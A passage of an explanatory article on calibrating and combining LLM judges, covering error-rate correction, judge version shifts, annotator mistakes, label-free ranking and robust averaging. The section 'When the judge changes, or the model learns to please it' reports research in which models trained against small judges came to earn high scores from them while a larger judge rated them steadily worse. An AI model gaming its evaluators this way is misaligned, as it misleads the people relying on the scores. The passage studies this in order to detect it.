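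The Rogan–Gladen assumption can fail badly when an evaluator compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but both judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Qwen than for Gemma. With one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33.0 points behind Qwen using one judge and 21.8 points behind using the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. If a known feature such as length affects the error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for each group of answers.

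All these methods estimate averages and don't identify which outputs are good, whereas the guarantee about panels concerns forecasts for single items. The estimated average can still help with those forecasts because it supplies the new base rate for the prevalence correction. In the example with 20% good outputs, the corrected probability of "good" is 0.43 after a pass and 0.03 after a fail.

### When the judge changes, or the model learns to please it

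Providers regularly replace the models behind AI judges. For calibration, an updated judge is a new judge with unknown error rates. An update can make the calibrated assessment worse even if the new version is just as informative as the old one. Suppose an update turns the strict judge from the earlier example into the lenient one. Each judge has a log loss of 0.551 with the probabilities calibrated for it. If the evaluator keeps using the strict judge's probabilities after the update, the log loss rises to 0.777.

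Real updates can be this large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 papers. Both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, yet Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity changed in all five version updates it tested, with no consistent direction even within one model family. An update can also remove information. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score.

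A provider might also update a judge without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) infers a silent update to GPT-4o from an effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. This is weak evidence, because the June result was exactly zero every time, which could also mean that something in the test had broken. An evaluator can check for changes by regularly rerunning the judge on the calibration set. If the verdicts have changed, the existing labels are enough to recalibrate.

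The existing labels are not enough if developers train a model to get high scores from the panel. Training rewards whatever the judges pass, including bad outputs that fool them, so the judges' error rates on the new outputs rise. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges eventually got very high scores from them. A much larger judge, which the researchers treated as the standard, scored the same models lower and lower as training went on. The decline was smaller when the small judges reasoned before scoring.

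Suppose that after such training, the 0.8 judge passes 95% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, and half of the outputs are still good. If the evaluator keeps using the old probabilities, the log loss is 0.882. The prevalence correction can't fix this, because the base rate has not changed. The evaluator needs labels for the trained model's outputs. A judge that was not used in the training is more likely to keep its old error rates, unless it shares the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit.

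### When the annotators are wrong

If the labels contain mistakes, the guarantee still holds, but only for predicting the annotators' labels. An extra judge cannot raise the lowest attainable loss on those labels, but it can raise the loss measured against the truth, especially if it shares the annotators' errors.

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of good items and 20% of bad items. Judge A gives the true answer on 90% of items, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. Judge B matches the annotators' labels on a random 95% of items, so it gives the true answer on only 77%. The evaluator has unlimited labels and uses a joint table.

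| Panel | Loss on the annotators' labels | Loss on the truth | Loss on the truth if the labels had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.573 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Judges A and B | 0.175 | 0.538 | 0.268 |

Adding judge B lowers the forecasts' accuracy on the truth from 90% to 77%. When the judges disagree, the calibrator follows B because B predicts the labels better. The forecasts would therefore seem much better when tested against the labels, even held-out ones. With correct labels, B would have been a useful addition.

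Random labelling errors that no judge shares do less damage. They make the forecasts for judge A too cautious, at 0.74 instead of 0.9. An evaluator who knows that 20% of labels are wrong can correct the forecast, since (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.9.

It is hard to tell how often judges share annotators' mistakes, because researchers usually check only the cases where they disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 such cases. The models were wrong in most of them, but the annotators were wrong in a significant portion. The paper speculates that shared mistakes are very rare, but it did not look for any. In the example with judges A and B, checking only the items on which the panel and the labels disagree would find just one in twenty of the annotators' errors. Checking a random sample of all the labels could also find errors that the panel shares.

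Agreement among judges doesn't show who is right either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judges may share a mistake, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The paper reports that its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

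Using an AI model's verdicts as labels makes the problem worse. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Individual judges also rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had marked simply as correct. If one of these judges supplied the labels, the others would look more accurate than they are.

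### Ranking models without labels

An evaluator without any labels can sometimes rank the models being assessed. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether this is possible depends on how many score levels the judge uses. A *simplex* is the set of all ways to divide probability among the levels. It is a line segment for two levels and a triangle for three.

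With pass-or-fail verdicts, a model's pass rate rises in a straight line with its true share of good outputs. The lenient judge, for example, would pass 72.5%, 77% and 81.5% of outputs from models whose true shares are 50%, 60% and 70%. An evaluator who doesn't know the judge's error rates can still see the correct order. This needs two assumptions:

- The judge has the same error rates for every model, which the authors call *strong constancy*.
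- The judge is more likely to pass a good output than a bad one.

The first assumption can be relaxed to allow for judges that favour their own answers. The ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models, as long as each judge treats all the other models alike. When a judge treats them differently, raw pass rates can misrank the models. On the biology questions, the raw pass rates from both judges put Gemma more than 11 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was ahead.

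Without labels, the true shares remain unknown even when the ranking is correct, as with the regression correction for biased judges. For the middle model, a pass from the lenient judge would mean a probability of 0.74, but a pass from a perfect judge with the same pass rates would mean a probability of 1, so pass rates alone can't calibrate a forecast.

With three or more levels, even the ranking may be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives two models these scores.

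| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if it marks down a third of the 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.10 |

If the judge is perfect, model B is better. But the judge might give a score of 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2. Then 75% of model A's answers would deserve a 2, compared with 30% of model B's, so A would be better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and more scores from the same judge would not show which is correct.

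Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not solve this problem, because each new judge brings its own unknown error rates. The proof uses each judge's scores separately. The pattern of agreement between judges could supply more information, but only with an assumption about how their errors are related.

The paper suggests stating such assumptions as prior probabilities and checking how much the ranking depends on them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.72 for simple averaging to 0.82. But on olympiad mathematics problems, the 95% intervals contained a model's true rank only 56% to 72% of the time under the main settings.

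### A robust average

A single bad judge can distort a plain average of the judges' scores. If three judges report 3, 3 and 300, the average is 102. Acharya and colleagues prove in the RoPoLL paper that the error from one bad judge has no upper limit, however large the panel, because the bad score can always be more extreme. They replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median, which is 3 in this example.

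The geometric median limits the error that corrupted scores can cause, provided that fewer than half of the scores are corrupted. The bound on this error depends on how much the uncorrupted scores vary and on the share that is corrupted, and it grows without limit as that share approaches one half. In a panel of three, the bound no longer holds if two judges are corrupted.

In the experiments, the researchers replaced some of the judges' scores with bad ones. When 40% of the scores were extreme, the typical error on one dataset was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. But valid scores there ran only from 0 to 4, so a range check would have caught most of the extreme ones, and even an error of 9.2 is too large to be useful. In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with either the lowest or the highest valid value, chosen at random. The errors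 were then 1.45 for the average and 1.18 for the geometric median. With no bad scores, the geometric median did worse than the average, by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at most.

The theorem assumes that the uncorrupted judges are right on average. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the geometric median will follow the majority and may discount the one judge that ignores length. A robust average protects against a faulty minority but not against a shared bias. It also does not turn scores into calibrated probabilities.

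### Why adding a judge carries no guarantee without labels

Without labels, adding a judge still cannot raise the lowest attainable risk. But the evaluator doesn't know which forecast attains it, and cannot check whether the new judge should get a positive weight, a negative weight or none.

Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right on 89.6% of items. Adding two independent judges that are right only 30% of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 71.6%. Someone who knew the accuracies would reverse the two new judges' verdicts, raising the five-judge majority's accuracy to 90.8%.

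An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone which judges are better than chance. If half of the items are good, three judges that are right 80% of the time and two that are right 30% of the time will produce the same pattern of verdicts as three that are right 20% of the time and two that are right 70% of the time, with good and bad swapped. The evaluator can rule out the second case by assuming that most of the judges are better than chance, much as CARE assumes that quality is the strongest hidden cause the judges share. A few labels can test this assumption. A judge that is right 80% of the time has a 97% chance of being right on at least six of ten labelled items, while one that is right 20% of the time will almost never get that many right.
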